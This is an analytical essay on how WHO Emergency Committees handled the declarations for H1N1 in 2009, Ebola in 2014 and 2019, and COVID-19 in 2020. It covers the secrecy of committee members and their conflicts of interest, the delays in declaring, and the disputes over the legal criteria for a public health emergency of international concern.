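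Still, the contracts changed what the committee's advice meant. A government that signs one agrees in advance to buy millions of doses if the experts find that the virus has taken hold in a second region, whether or not it is dangerous enough to justify the purchase. Governments had good reason to sign, because the world could make vaccine for only a fraction of its population, and a government that waited to see how severe the disease was might find that others had bought the supply. But the arrangement makes the experts' finding matter to everyone with a stake in the purchase. Manufacturers gain if the experts find early that the virus has spread, while a government that doubts the need for the vaccine gains if they wait. The experts know that their answer will trigger the purchases, so they may start to ask for more evidence than the definition requires.

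The best evidence of such pressure in 2009 is of governments seeking delay. At the World Health Assembly in May, several countries made what the committee's chair, John Mackenzie, called "quite an impassioned plea" against moving to Phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission in more countries. Mackenzie told the Fineberg review that the change had "a number of ramifications" and that the committee wanted to be "absolutely certain before we jumped to that level", although the definition of Phase 6 did not require certainty. By 9 June, two days before the declaration, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Some committee members later said the decision had come too late, and none of those who answered the reviewers' questions thought it premature.

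Members also complained that they had to reach scientific conclusions with political and financial consequences, and some proposed separate groups for scientific and policy advice. This would help with the advice on what governments should do, but the scientific group would still be under pressure because its members would know which finding activated the purchase contracts. Governments could do more to reduce that pressure by tying purchases to evidence of severity, or by keeping the decision to buy for themselves.

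### Why the WHO kept the names secret

The WHO usually kept the members of its expert committees anonymous while they served. The WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009) explained that members signed a confidentiality agreement and declared their interests to the WHO. The public could not see the declarations.

There is a serious case for keeping the members' names secret. About a dozen people were advising on a finding that could release large contracts and disrupt the trade of whole countries, and anyone who knew their names would have known whom to lobby. Mackenzie, a professor of tropical infectious diseases at Curtin University in Australia, had worked with the WHO during the SARS outbreak of 2003 and had seen experts come under pressure from drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments. He thought anonymity "absolutely essential" and wanted it written into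 the committee's terms of reference. The members were mostly scientists and health officials with other jobs, and the WHO would have had to give them legal and media support if it had named them. Lobbying can also distort a decision before anyone notices, while the public can still examine the members' interests afterwards. *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) reported that the WHO had always planned to publish the names once the committee disbanded, so on this argument secrecy only delayed that scrutiny.

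The members' own accounts give the argument some support. The reviewers wrote to all fifteen members, and eight replied, as did an adviser to the committee. None of the nine had noticed any pressure from third parties, which is to be expected if anonymity had worked, but also if nobody had tried to lobby them. Five of the nine favoured publishing the names, and four, including Mackenzie, opposed it.

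The WHO had designed the practice of withholding members' names for expert meetings that often last a single day, after which it publishes the names. This committee served for more than fifteen months. During that time governments bought the vaccine and citizens decided whether to take it, so later scrutiny came too late to inform either choice. Anonymity also could not remove existing ties. A company funding research in a member's laboratory already had contact with that expert, whether or not the WHO published the names. Nor did anonymity stop governments from pleading for delay, because they could appeal to Chan openly at the Assembly without knowing who her advisers were.

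### The accusations of June 2010

In July 2009, critics began to accuse the WHO of serving the drug industry. The WHO did not answer them publicly until December. By then, most cases had been mild, which made the criticism more plausible to many people. In June 2010, two investigations brought the accusation wide attention.

On 4 June 2010, the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, published *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), which examined the scientists who had helped the WHO plan for an influenza pandemic. Some of them had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from the guidance they wrote, and the WHO had never publicly disclosed this. The evidence mainly concerned guidance written before the outbreak, on matters such as stockpiling antiviral drugs, and did not show that anyone had bought the advice to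 declare a pandemic. But while the membership of the committee advising on the declaration was secret, readers could not tell whether it included the same scientists.

Four days later, Chan wrote in reply, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making," according to *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010). She could vouch for her own decisions, but she could not prove that commercial interests had not influenced the advisers she would not name.

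The other investigation came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national legislators with no authority over the WHO. Several of its members had complained about the pandemic in January, and Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, wrote the report. The Assembly adopted his conclusions on 24 June by 60 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) criticised "the waste of large sums of public money", unjustified public fears and "grave shortcomings" in transparency, and blamed European and national health authorities as well as the WHO. PACE (2010) also announced that it had found "overwhelming evidence" that the WHO had vastly overrated the seriousness of the pandemic.

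The complaint about transparency was well founded, since the WHO was still withholding the names. The charge of exaggeration relied more on hindsight. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, and the real toll may have been much higher because many people died without being tested. Doctors also had reason to worry early on. In one study of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals by 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Many of the patients were young. Governments had to order vaccine before anyone knew how typical these cases were.

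### Who was on the committee?

In June 2010, the BMJ wrote that the WHO's emergency committee had 16 secret members. The WHO published their names and declared interests after it ended the emergency on 10 August, and news reports then disagreed on the total. Sukkar counted 16 "experts/advisors", five of them with ties to the drug industry, while KFF Health News' *WHO Releases H1N1 Emergency Committee Roster* (2010) relayed an agency report that five of fifteen experts had such ties.

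The WHO's original list names fifteen members and one adviser. The non-profit group KEI copied it in full in *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee*, and Healio's *WHO reveals names of H1N1 emergency committee* (2010) has the same sixteen people. At most fourteen members served at any one time, because Lawson Ahadzie of Ghana left after the fifth meeting to join the WHO's staff and Muhammad Akbar Chaudhry of Pakistan joined at the sixth. The WHO's current web page, *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, lists only fourteen members because it omits Wing Hong Seto of Hong Kong, an original member.

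Five members and the adviser declared interests.

| Person | Role | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Monto | Member | Consultancies for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, each paying under $10,000; a Sanofi Pasteur grant to his research unit |
| Nancy Cox | Member | Funding from the drug industry's international federation for her unit at the CDC |
| John Wood | Member | Contract research by his unit for vaccine companies |
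| Maria Zambon | Member | Vaccine companies' funding for contract work in her laboratory |
| Claude Thibeault | Member | Consultant medical adviser to the International Air Transport Association |
| Neil Ferguson | Adviser | Consultancies for Roche and GSK Biologicals, ending in 2007, paying under $7,000 that year |

Four of the fifteen members therefore had ties to the drug industry, and so did the adviser, Ferguson. The agency's "five of fifteen" appears to count him as a member. Among the members, only Monto declared personal payments from drug companies. Cox, Wood and Zambon worked in public laboratories that took industry money for influenza research. That is a weaker tie, but it could still matter to a scientist whose unit depends on the money.

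Thibeault's interest attracted less attention, although it was relevant to the committee's main formal task. Throughout the emergency the committee supported a recommendation against closing borders or restricting travel, which suited the airlines. The advice was also medically sound, because the virus had already spread too widely to contain. By contrast, the committee's terms of reference did not ask it to decide whether companies should make a new vaccine, though on 27 April it advised the WHO to help develop one.

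The WHO had shown the declarations to the other members and judged that none of the interests justified excluding anyone. That judgement may well have been reasonable, because influenza specialists often work with vaccine companies, and a committee that excluded them all would have lacked expertise it needed. But outsiders saw the declarations only after every decision had been made and two months of headlines about hidden conflicts had appeared.

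### What the Fineberg review found

Chan proposed a review of the WHO's response, and its Executive Board agreed to it in January 2010. The reviewers held their hearings in Geneva in front of governments, campaign groups and journalists. They questioned vaccine executives as well as prominent critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee. They deliberated in private. They had unrestricted access to internal WHO documents, and signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. They published their draft conclusions for comment before their final meeting in March 2011.

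The review itself began with a conflict of interest, because two of its original members, Mackenzie and Anthony Evans, had served on the Emergency Committee whose work it was examining. Both resigned during the review and then gave evidence to it.

On the central charge, the Fineberg review found "no evidence of attempted or actual influence by commercial interests" on the WHO's advice or decisions. The reviewers added that no critic had produced direct evidence of any. Their finding has limits, since documents and interviews are more likely to reveal an attempt to buy a decision than a habit of seeing things as the industry does, and seven committee members had not answered their questions. The timing is stronger evidence against the charge, because companies that controlled the decision would have wanted Phase 6 early, but the WHO waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in several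 regions. The reviewers thought that public health's ethos of acting early to prevent deaths explained the WHO's conduct better than hidden payments did. That is plausible, although such an ethos can also bias advice, and no declaration of interests would reveal it.

The reviewers were much more critical of how the WHO had handled the committee. They accepted that anonymity was an honest attempt to protect the members, but concluded that the WHO should have published the names from the start. They found that it had managed potential conflicts of interest too slowly and without clear enough procedures. They also faulted Chan for consulting only three members before moving to Phase 5. They thought her advisers should still be able to speak in confidence, but that this made it more important for the WHO to be open about how it chose them. They recommended that the WHO disclose each member's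 background and relationships when it proposed appointing them, and let the public comment during a probationary period. They also wanted an ethics officer and clear rules for disqualifying members.

Critics believed that the WHO had removed severity from its definition of a pandemic in time for H1N1, and this charge was harder to judge. On 4 May 2009 a WHO web page still described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff deleted the phrase later that day without noting the change. The reviewers accepted that the page had described a feared pandemic of avian influenza, and that the official phases had never made severity a requirement. They still thought that the unannounced edit had invited suspicion.

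They were somewhat generous to the WHO about the history. In its 1999 guidance, the WHO said it would declare a pandemic once a virus had spread to several countries "with consistent disease patterns indicating that serious morbidity and mortality is likely" in part of the population. This reads like a severity requirement, but the WHO had already dropped it from the description of Phase 6 in the 2005 edition, four years before H1N1 appeared, so it cannot have done so to help sell vaccines for that virus.

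The reviewers found the phases needlessly complicated. Governments had used them to plan ahead, to describe the global situation and to trigger action, and a scale that suited one purpose did not always suit the others. The global phases seemed late to countries the virus reached early and premature to those it reached later. The reviewers suggested reducing the scale to three phases and measuring severity separately, stating how uncertain each estimate was.

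### What changed afterwards

In 2011 the World Health Assembly urged governments to support all fifteen of the review's recommendations, as the WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records. By 2023 the WHO was publishing the names of committee members while they were still serving, and it now checks their interests again for each meeting. Since the 2024 amendments took effect, the treaty has also required the Director-General to send states the names, but it does not provide for public comment on appointments. The committees' discussions remain private, though later committees' published statements give more information about the advice.

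The amendments also made severity a criterion for the highest level of alert again, since a pandemic emergency depends partly on whether health systems can cope. When Chan declared Phase 6 on 11 June 2009, the WHO judged that hospitals in most countries were coping, so she might have struggled to justify a pandemic emergency under the current rules.

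## Why did the Ebola declarations of 2014 and 2019 come late?

In 2014 the WHO knew about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa for more than four months before declaring an emergency. Director-General Margaret Chan waited nearly all of that time before convening an Emergency Committee. In the next large outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee met three times between October 2018 and June 2019 and advised against a declaration each time. The first delay therefore happened because officials were slow to ask for advice, and the second mainly because the committee advised them to wait. In both outbreaks, people at the WHO or advising it feared that a declaration would do more harm than good, partly because other governments might restrict travel and trade.

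### West Africa: four months before the committee met

Ebola can cause organ failure and kill most of the people it infects, and in 2014 there was no licensed vaccine or treatment. The West African outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, and the WHO received official notice of it on 23 March 2014, according to *The Law of Responsibility and the World Health Organisation* (Eccleston-Turner and McArdle, 2020). The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and memos that show what WHO staff knew in the following months, and CBS News published its account as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. The committee first discussed Ebola at a two-day meeting that began on 6 August, according to Scoop's *Ebola* (2014).

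| Date in 2014 | Extent of the outbreak | Events at the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Cases in Guinea, reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone | Staff warn the WHO's Africa director that health workers are dying |
| Mid-April | At least 100 deaths in Guinea | An Ebola expert in the Africa office asks Geneva for experienced responders |
| 4–10 June | More cases than in any earlier Ebola outbreak (the record was 425) | Staff in Africa propose declaring an emergency, and senior staff in Geneva argue against it |
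| 6 August | | The Emergency Committee meets |
| 8 August | 1,779 confirmed and suspected cases, nearly 1,000 deaths | Chan declares a PHEIC |

On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, wrote to Sylvie Briand, the head of the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases. He said senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency, and asked for her advice. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help to control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. She preferred "other diplomatic means for now".

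On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo warning that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, which is the kind of risk to other states that the definition of a PHEIC describes. But they advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". Chan did not convene the committee for another eight weeks. She later told an audience in London that the first sign of a possible global emergency had come in late July, when a dying traveller flew from Liberia to Nigeria, but her staff had raised the possibility in the memo more than a month earlier.

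### Political and economic reasons for waiting

Some of the political pressure came from Guinea. Its health ministry reported only confirmed cases and deaths to the WHO, leaving out suspected and probable ones, which made the outbreak look smaller. Pierre Formenty, the WHO's leading Ebola expert in the field, wrote that officials wanted to reassure foreigners working in the mining industry. Guinea is also overwhelmingly Muslim, and its government had reason to fear that Saudi Arabia would bar Guinean pilgrims from the hajj in October. A government spokesman denied that Guinea had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

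In March 2015 a WHO spokeswoman told reporters that "political considerations did not play a role" in the timing of the declaration and that people had misread the leaked documents, CTV News reported. Briand's explanation is hard to reconcile with that denial. She accepted that the WHO had made some wrong decisions but thought postponing the alert had made sense, because for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant you're signing".

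The official review supported the critics. At the request of the WHO's Executive Board, Chan had set up a panel of outside experts, which found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration in its final report (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015). The panel attributed the delays partly to poor information, because case definitions conflicted and families hid their sick. It also cited the WHO's reluctance to challenge governments, its worries about the economies of the affected countries, and the criticism it had received for declaring an emergency too readily over H1N1 in 2009.

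WHO staff were also overstretched. Polio had become an international emergency in May, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) was spreading in the Arabian peninsula, and the department that handled outbreaks had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013. Those pressures help to explain why the WHO sent too few experienced people to Guinea. They explain less well why it had not yet convened a committee on Ebola, because a committee can meet by teleconference at short notice and the WHO had convened others that spring. In June senior staff considered whether to convene one for Ebola and gave diplomatic reasons for not doing so.

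### Would another alarm have helped?

The panel objected that a PHEIC is a "binary decision" and suggested an intermediate alert that would also bring in the committee earlier. David Fidler, a specialist in international health law, disagreed in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015). He pointed out that a Director-General can already draw attention to an outbreak by convening the committee without declaring a PHEIC. Chan had done so nine times for MERS. Fidler criticised the panel for concentrating on the declaration and never explaining why Chan had not convened a committee on Ebola.

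Fidler was right about the law, and the June memo explains much of the delay. Senior staff thought the affected governments would resent a committee meeting almost as much as a declaration. They would probably have objected to a new intermediate alert for the same reason, unless someone other than the Director-General and senior staff could trigger it.

Another independent panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, proposed in late 2015 that a standing committee, protected from political pressure, should share responsibility for declarations. Such a committee would not have had to wait for Chan's invitation. But giving experts more power speeds up declarations only if the experts favour declaring, and in the Congo they did not.

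The WHO had meanwhile corrected the fault that drew the most criticism in 2009 by publishing the committee members' names on 8 August, together with the recommendations. Two weeks later, in *The WHO's new emergency powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014) judged that the organisation was performing well and had learned from H1N1. They were right about transparency, but publishing members' names cannot help before a committee exists. Nobody outside the WHO could see in June that officials had considered convening one and decided against it.

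It is uncertain how much harm the delay did. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor who had worked on an earlier Ebola outbreak, thought a quicker alarm would have saved lives. After the declaration, the United States promised up to 3,000 troops, and Britain, France, China and Cuba also sent or pledged help. But the epidemic was much larger by then than it had been in June, so this response is only weak evidence of what an earlier declaration would have brought. Bruce Aylward, the WHO's top Ebola official, said the main response to the declaration had been to restrict travel.

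### Three refusals in the Congo

On 1 August 2018 the Congolese health ministry notified the WHO of an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province where armed groups were fighting. Cases followed in neighbouring Ituri. The response was much stronger than in West Africa four years earlier. Health workers had an experimental vaccine and gave it to each patient's contacts and to the contacts of those contacts. The UN peacekeeping mission provided transport and security. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan as Director-General in 2017, convened a committee eleven weeks after the notification.

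The committee's public statements addressed the three parts of the PHEIC definition unevenly.

| Meeting | Cases (deaths) | Extraordinary event | Risk to other states | Coordinated international response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 (139) | No explicit finding | Very high in the region, low globally | No explicit finding, but the "entire international community" should support the response |
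| 12 April 2019 | 1,206 (764) | No explicit finding | Very high in the region | No explicit finding, but "no added benefit" from a PHEIC |
| 14 June 2019 | About 2,100 (1,411) | Met | Met, with cases in Uganda | Not met, because formal recommendations would not improve the response |

At the October meeting, the committee listed the conflict, the local population's mistrust and cases with no known link to earlier ones. It concluded that the situation was "likely to deteriorate significantly" unless the response intensified. WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018) does not explain why these facts fell short of a PHEIC. The next day, WHO (2018) published a notice that gave the "strength and tempo of current response operations" as the main reason for not declaring one.

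Good contact tracing and vaccination make the virus less likely to cross a border, so the quality of the response is relevant to the risk. It is much less relevant to whether the event is extraordinary or may need international coordination. By October the WHO, the peacekeepers and foreign aid groups were already working together in North Kivu, which suggests that the outbreak needed international coordination.

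Outside experts began pressing for a new meeting. In February 2019 Lawrence Gostin, director of a global health law institute at Georgetown University, and several colleagues wrote in the medical journal *The Lancet* that the outbreak was far from controlled. KFF's *WHO Director General Should Reconvene Emergency Committee, Consider Declaring PHEIC* summarises their comment.

When the committee met again in April, the case count had risen more than fivefold to 1,206 (*Congo Ebola outbreak not a public health emergency of international concern*, 2019). The chair, Robert Steffen, explained the second refusal by saying that the disease "has not spread internationally over many months" and that a declaration would add no benefit because good work was already under way (CIDRAP, *WHO experts*). He said in a WHO recording (2019) that members had decided "almost unanimously", a detail missing from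 the committee's written statement.

Steffen's point about spread has some merit. People cross the Congo's borders with nine countries every day, yet after eight months none of those countries had reported a case from this outbreak. Border screening may have been working, and the official risk rating may have been too high. But the definition refers to a risk to other states, which an outbreak can pose before anyone carries the virus abroad. The committee itself still described the risk of regional spread as very high.

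In June the virus reached Uganda, where two people died. At WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019), the committee accepted that this was international spread and that the outbreak was an extraordinary event. It still advised against a declaration because it believed formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response. Members disagreed, and they also discussed the possible consequences of a declaration and how WHO could manage them. The Lancet editorial *The politics of PHEIC* (2019) noted that the decision surprised most observers.

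Tedros accepted the advice each time, although he could have overruled it. In June he told reporters that the outbreak did not pose a global health threat but was "very much an emergency", according to Healio (2019). The definition requires only a risk to other states, not a global threat.

### The argument that a declaration would bring no benefit

The committee set out this argument most plainly in April. By then it had given much of what temporary recommendations would contain as ordinary "public health advice". It had told the neighbouring countries to prepare and to vaccinate health workers, recommended screening departing travellers, and asked governments not to restrict travel or trade. A declaration would have made this advice formal but not binding. If the declaration also provoked border closures, the Congo and its neighbours could end up worse off.

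The fear of restrictions was reasonable after the West African epidemic. The Interim Assessment Panel found that more than 40 countries had taken measures in 2014 that went beyond the WHO's recommendations and significantly interfered with international traffic. Few of them told the WHO, and some never justified their measures when asked. The measures damaged the affected economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. They also gave governments a reason not to report future outbreaks.

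The declaration may not have caused the travel restrictions of 2014. Neighbouring countries were already limiting travel as the epidemic grew that summer, and governments elsewhere had reason to worry about Ebola with or without a declaration. Fidler blamed the restrictions partly on a loss of trust. He described the Regulations as a political bargain, in which governments avoid excessive restrictions while the affected states and the WHO work to contain the disease. Once the WHO and the West African governments had failed to do that, he argued, other states would not accept criticism for imposing excessive restrictions. If he is right, waiting to declare an emergency may make restrictions more likely, because the outbreak is already out of control by the time the declaration comes.

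The weakest part of the argument concerned money. In WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (April 2019), the committee asked for "substantial, immediate and sustained additional financial support" and in the next sentence found "no added benefit" in a declaration. Attracting donors is not a PHEIC's legal purpose, but governments and aid agencies expect it to have that effect. The committee could have argued that a declaration would not bring in much more money, or that the harm from restrictions would outweigh the benefit of extra funding, but it published neither argument.

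The response lacked security as well as money. More funding could not make North Kivu safe, and violence there was one of the main reasons the outbreak persisted. After the declaration, Yap Boum, an epidemiologist working in the region, argued for modest expectations in *Why declaring Ebola a public health emergency isn’t a silver bullet*. The emergency lasted until 26 June 2020, eleven months after Tedros declared it.

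### What changed with the case in Goma

In mid-July 2019 doctors found a case in Goma, a large Congolese city on the border with Rwanda. Tedros reconvened the committee about a month after its last meeting. Gostin (2019) called the Goma case "the precipitating event". The committee now advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC. Tedros declared one on 17 July and issued the committee's advice as temporary recommendations, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*.

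The outbreak became more dangerous when it reached Goma, because the city has an airport and a busy border crossing, and contacts are harder to trace in a city than in a village. Formal recommendations also became more useful, since Rwanda and other countries would now have to decide whether to keep their borders open. A committee member who had opposed a declaration in June could therefore have supported one in July without being inconsistent.

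The Goma case, however, added less to the legal grounds for a declaration than the Uganda cases had. Goma is a Congolese city, so a case there only raised the risk of spread abroad, whereas the June cases had already crossed a border. The committee had accepted in June that the outbreak was extraordinary and spreading internationally, and the outbreak had already needed help from several countries since the previous autumn. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO declaring the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic*, Nathalie MacDermott, a researcher at Imperial College London, said on the day of the declaration that the conditions had been met earlier. She also called the committee's earlier reluctance understandable, given the region's poverty and the likelihood of trade and travel restrictions. Trade remained a concern, and Fletcher (2019), in *Ebola Emergency Shadowed By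 Cross-Border Risks, Funding Gaps & Vaccine Challenges*, expected the declaration to help raise aid but also to threaten the local trade that depended on open borders.

### A legal test or a political forecast?

Critics objected that the committee had replaced the legal test with a forecast of how governments would react. Their best evidence is the June advice. Under the legal definition, the committee had to consider whether the event might "require a coordinated international response", but it considered the narrower question of whether temporary recommendations would improve the response already under way. An outbreak can need international coordination even if another set of non-binding recommendations would add nothing to it.

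The committee also had defenders. Johan Giesecke, a Swedish epidemiologist, wrote *The truth about PHEICs* on behalf of a group that advises the WHO on infectious hazards. KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation* notes that he stressed that the decision belongs to the Director-General. A broader defence is that advice which ignores consequences is useless to whoever must act on it. If the members believed that a declaration would ground the flights carrying doctors to North Kivu, Tedros needed to know. The Regulations partly support this defence, because Article 12 requires the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic.

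How far consequences can count depends on whether the Director-General must declare an emergency once an event meets the definition. Fidler reads the power as discretionary. Eccleston-Turner and McArdle disagree, arguing that the WHO is legally obliged to declare when the criteria are met and that it breached this obligation in 2014. Article 12 requires the Director-General to determine whether an event is a PHEIC, which sounds more like a finding of fact than a policy choice, but its unranked list of considerations leaves much room for judgement. Eccleston-Turner and McArdle concede that the law on the responsibility of international organisations is hard to apply, so the dispute has had little practical effect.

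Neither reading justifies what the committee did in June. If the Director-General has discretion, the committee could have advised that the outbreak met the definition and left Tedros to decide whether the likely restrictions were a good enough reason to wait. If the Director-General must declare an emergency once an outbreak meets the criteria, those restrictions could not have justified waiting. The defenders are right that the Director-General needs advice about consequences, but the committee could have given that advice separately, with its reasons and evidence.

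The committee's advice was harder to use because it mixed epidemiology with a guess about border closures. Tedros had his own duty to consider the effect on travel and trade, so he risked counting it twice if the committee had already allowed for it. Outsiders could not tell how much each had contributed to the refusal.

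## How did the committee shape the start and the end of the COVID-19 emergency?

In January 2020, Tedros convened an Emergency Committee on a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Its members split evenly on 22 January, still disagreed the next day, and backed a declaration almost unanimously on 30 January. Tedros waited for their agreement, which delayed the declaration by eight days. Most governments then did little until March, so the delay probably mattered less than their slow response. In May 2023 the committee advised Tedros to end the emergency, after months of debate about what might be lost by doing so.

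### Three weeks before the first meeting

The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a bulletin by Wuhan's health authorities, a disease-monitoring website and an inquiry from Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control. It alerted every government on 5 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. A week later, Chinese experts said on television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. This chronology comes from *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which was led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia.

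The committee first met on 22 January. In its *Second report on progress* (2021), the panel wrote that it was "not clear" why the committee had not met sooner. Tedros could have convened it after the Thai case, which showed that travellers were carrying the virus abroad.

Until 20 January, the WHO described transmission between people only as a possibility, waiting for evidence before it raised an alarm. The Independent Panel thought that, given what doctors already knew about respiratory infections, the WHO could have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people unless the evidence showed otherwise.

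### An even split

The members met by teleconference and heard from officials of China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea. The information changed considerably between meetings.

| Meeting | Chinese case data | Known transmission between people | Committee's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Details of 291 patients | Among close contacts and in health care | Evenly split |
| 23 January | 557 confirmed cases, 17 deaths | Fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, second-generation cases elsewhere in China | Still divided, advice against a declaration |
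| 30 January | 7,711 confirmed cases, 170 deaths | In at least three other countries as well | Almost unanimously in favour |

At the press conference on 22 January, a journalist from *Science* said the criteria for an emergency seemed to have been met, and asked why the members were hesitating. The chair, Didier Houssin, replied that the Chinese data on severity and transmissibility were still too imprecise. The proportion of patients dying looked much lower than in earlier coronavirus outbreaks, and the committee wanted more information about this (Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript* (2020)).

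The severity of the disease was hard to judge. The 291 patients included those ill enough to need hospital care, so the data could have made the disease look deadlier than it was. The data could also have understated the death rate, because some of the patients still in hospital might die. The committee on H1N1 had faced similar uncertainty, and critics later accused the WHO of exaggerating that threat.

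That evening Wuhan announced that it was shutting its public transport. Tedros asked the members to meet again the next day to study the new measures and the latest figures. *WHO Refrains From Declaring Public Health Emergency Now Over Coronavirus Virus Outbreak* (Ren and Fletcher, 2020) reports that China reassured them that the lockdown was a precaution, not a response to an unreported change in the pattern of infection.

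Some of the other new information was more worrying. On 22 January WHO officials had said they knew of no third- or fourth-generation cases. The next day China reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, which meant the virus had already passed along a chain of people. The members also saw a first estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others on average. If that figure is above one, an outbreak will grow unless behaviour or control measures change. The committee had asked for better evidence on transmissibility, but it did not change its advice when it received evidence within a day that the virus was spreading well.

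Down To Earth's *Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet* (2020) reported that members who wanted a declaration pointed to the rising number of cases. Their opponents cited the small number of cases abroad and China's efforts to contain the virus, according to a New York Times report relayed by KFF. Those efforts were relevant to the risk, as the response in North Kivu had been in 2018. But China's lockdown had only just begun, and nobody yet knew whether it would work.

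The small number of cases abroad was also weaker evidence than it looked. The Independent Panel noted that testing was at first limited to people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan. Such testing would miss people who had caught the virus locally.

Members also seem to have disagreed about what counted as international spread. In *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, Eccleston-Turner reports that they were divided over whether travellers infected in China were enough, or whether the virus had to be spreading within another country. Mike Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, had told journalists that the important distinction might be whether an arriving case led to local transmission. The definition requires only a risk of international spread, and people had already carried the virus to several other countries. Eccleston-Turner concludes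 that the outbreak met the definition when the committee first met.

He also objects to Houssin's explanation on 23 January that "now is not the time". Houssin did not say which part of the definition the outbreak had failed to meet. According to the committee's statement (WHO, 2020), several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because of its "restrictive and binary nature". That is a reason to dislike the available choice, but it doesn't help establish whether the outbreak met the definition.

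### Why Tedros waited for agreement

Youngmee Jee, a South Korean infectious disease specialist who sat on the committee, published an account of the meetings two months later. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, Jee (2020) wrote that a declaration "requires a consensus of committee members" and that there was none at the first meeting. The Regulations do not require consensus, and Jee says later in the article that the Director-General has the authority to make the final decision.

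Her account suggests that at least one member treated consensus as a condition for declaring. The committee's statement similarly treated an even split as advice against a declaration. It reports "divergent views" on 22 January and then says that the advice was that the event did not constitute a PHEIC. The committee could instead have reported that half its members favoured declaring, given both sides' reasons, and left Tedros to decide.

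It is unclear whether the members voted, or whether they were evenly split. Ren and Fletcher mention a vote, and Eccleston-Turner describes a tied one. When a reporter asked Houssin whether there had been a tie, he answered, "50, 50, even". Villarreal (2022), in *Pandemics, Expertise and Deliberation at the International Level*, says that these committees mostly decide by consensus and that a slight majority opposed the declaration. Jee counts fifteen members, so an even split would have required at least one to be absent or take no side.

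Tedros said on 22 January that he needed more evidence and would decide only after considering all of it. He was also following custom, since no Director-General had ever gone against an Emergency Committee's advice, as Villarreal notes. But with the members so evenly divided, Tedros would have had considerable expert support for declaring an emergency.

Relations with China may have been another reason for waiting. *WHO Reconsiders Public Health Emergency Declaration Over Wuhan Coronavirus* (Fletcher, 2020) reported speculation that the WHO was reluctant to declare an emergency while the Chinese authorities opposed it. Villarreal offers the more sympathetic explanation that the WHO needed China's data and could not force the government to supply them. Tedros met Chinese leaders in Beijing on 27 and 28 January, according to the WHO, and reconvened the committee as soon as he returned.

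Neither explanation has direct proof. If the WHO did delay to protect its access to China, it is hard to tell whether the delay helped. The declaration did not prevent a joint mission of international and Chinese experts from working in China from 16 to 24 February, but an earlier one might have made Beijing less willing to agree to the mission.

### What had changed by 30 January

China's confirmed cases had risen almost fourteenfold in a week, although part of the increase came from better detection of earlier infections. China also had 12,167 suspected cases. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) reports 83 cases in 18 other countries, seven of them in people who had not been to China. By the time Tedros spoke that evening, the total outside China had reached 98, and the virus had spread between people in Germany, Japan, Vietnam and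 the United States.

These local infections settled the main disagreement about international spread. Jee says the members reached consensus after following the virus's spread in other countries. The committee now found that the outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day.

In Rev's *Transcript* (2020) of the press conference, Tedros says that he declared the emergency mainly because of what was happening outside China. He feared that the virus would reach countries with weaker health systems, and insisted that the declaration was "not a vote of no confidence in China". That fear would have been just as reasonable a week earlier. The new evidence made it easier for the members to agree, but it is less clear that the outbreak had crossed a legal threshold that week.

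Another reason Houssin gave for a declaration was that he thought it would help the WHO to challenge what he called "questionable measures", which some countries had already imposed on travellers by January 2020. The WHO could already question such measures, but a declaration gave it formal recommendations to compare them with. In the committee's 2019 discussions of Ebola, members had instead worried that a declaration would provoke travel restrictions.

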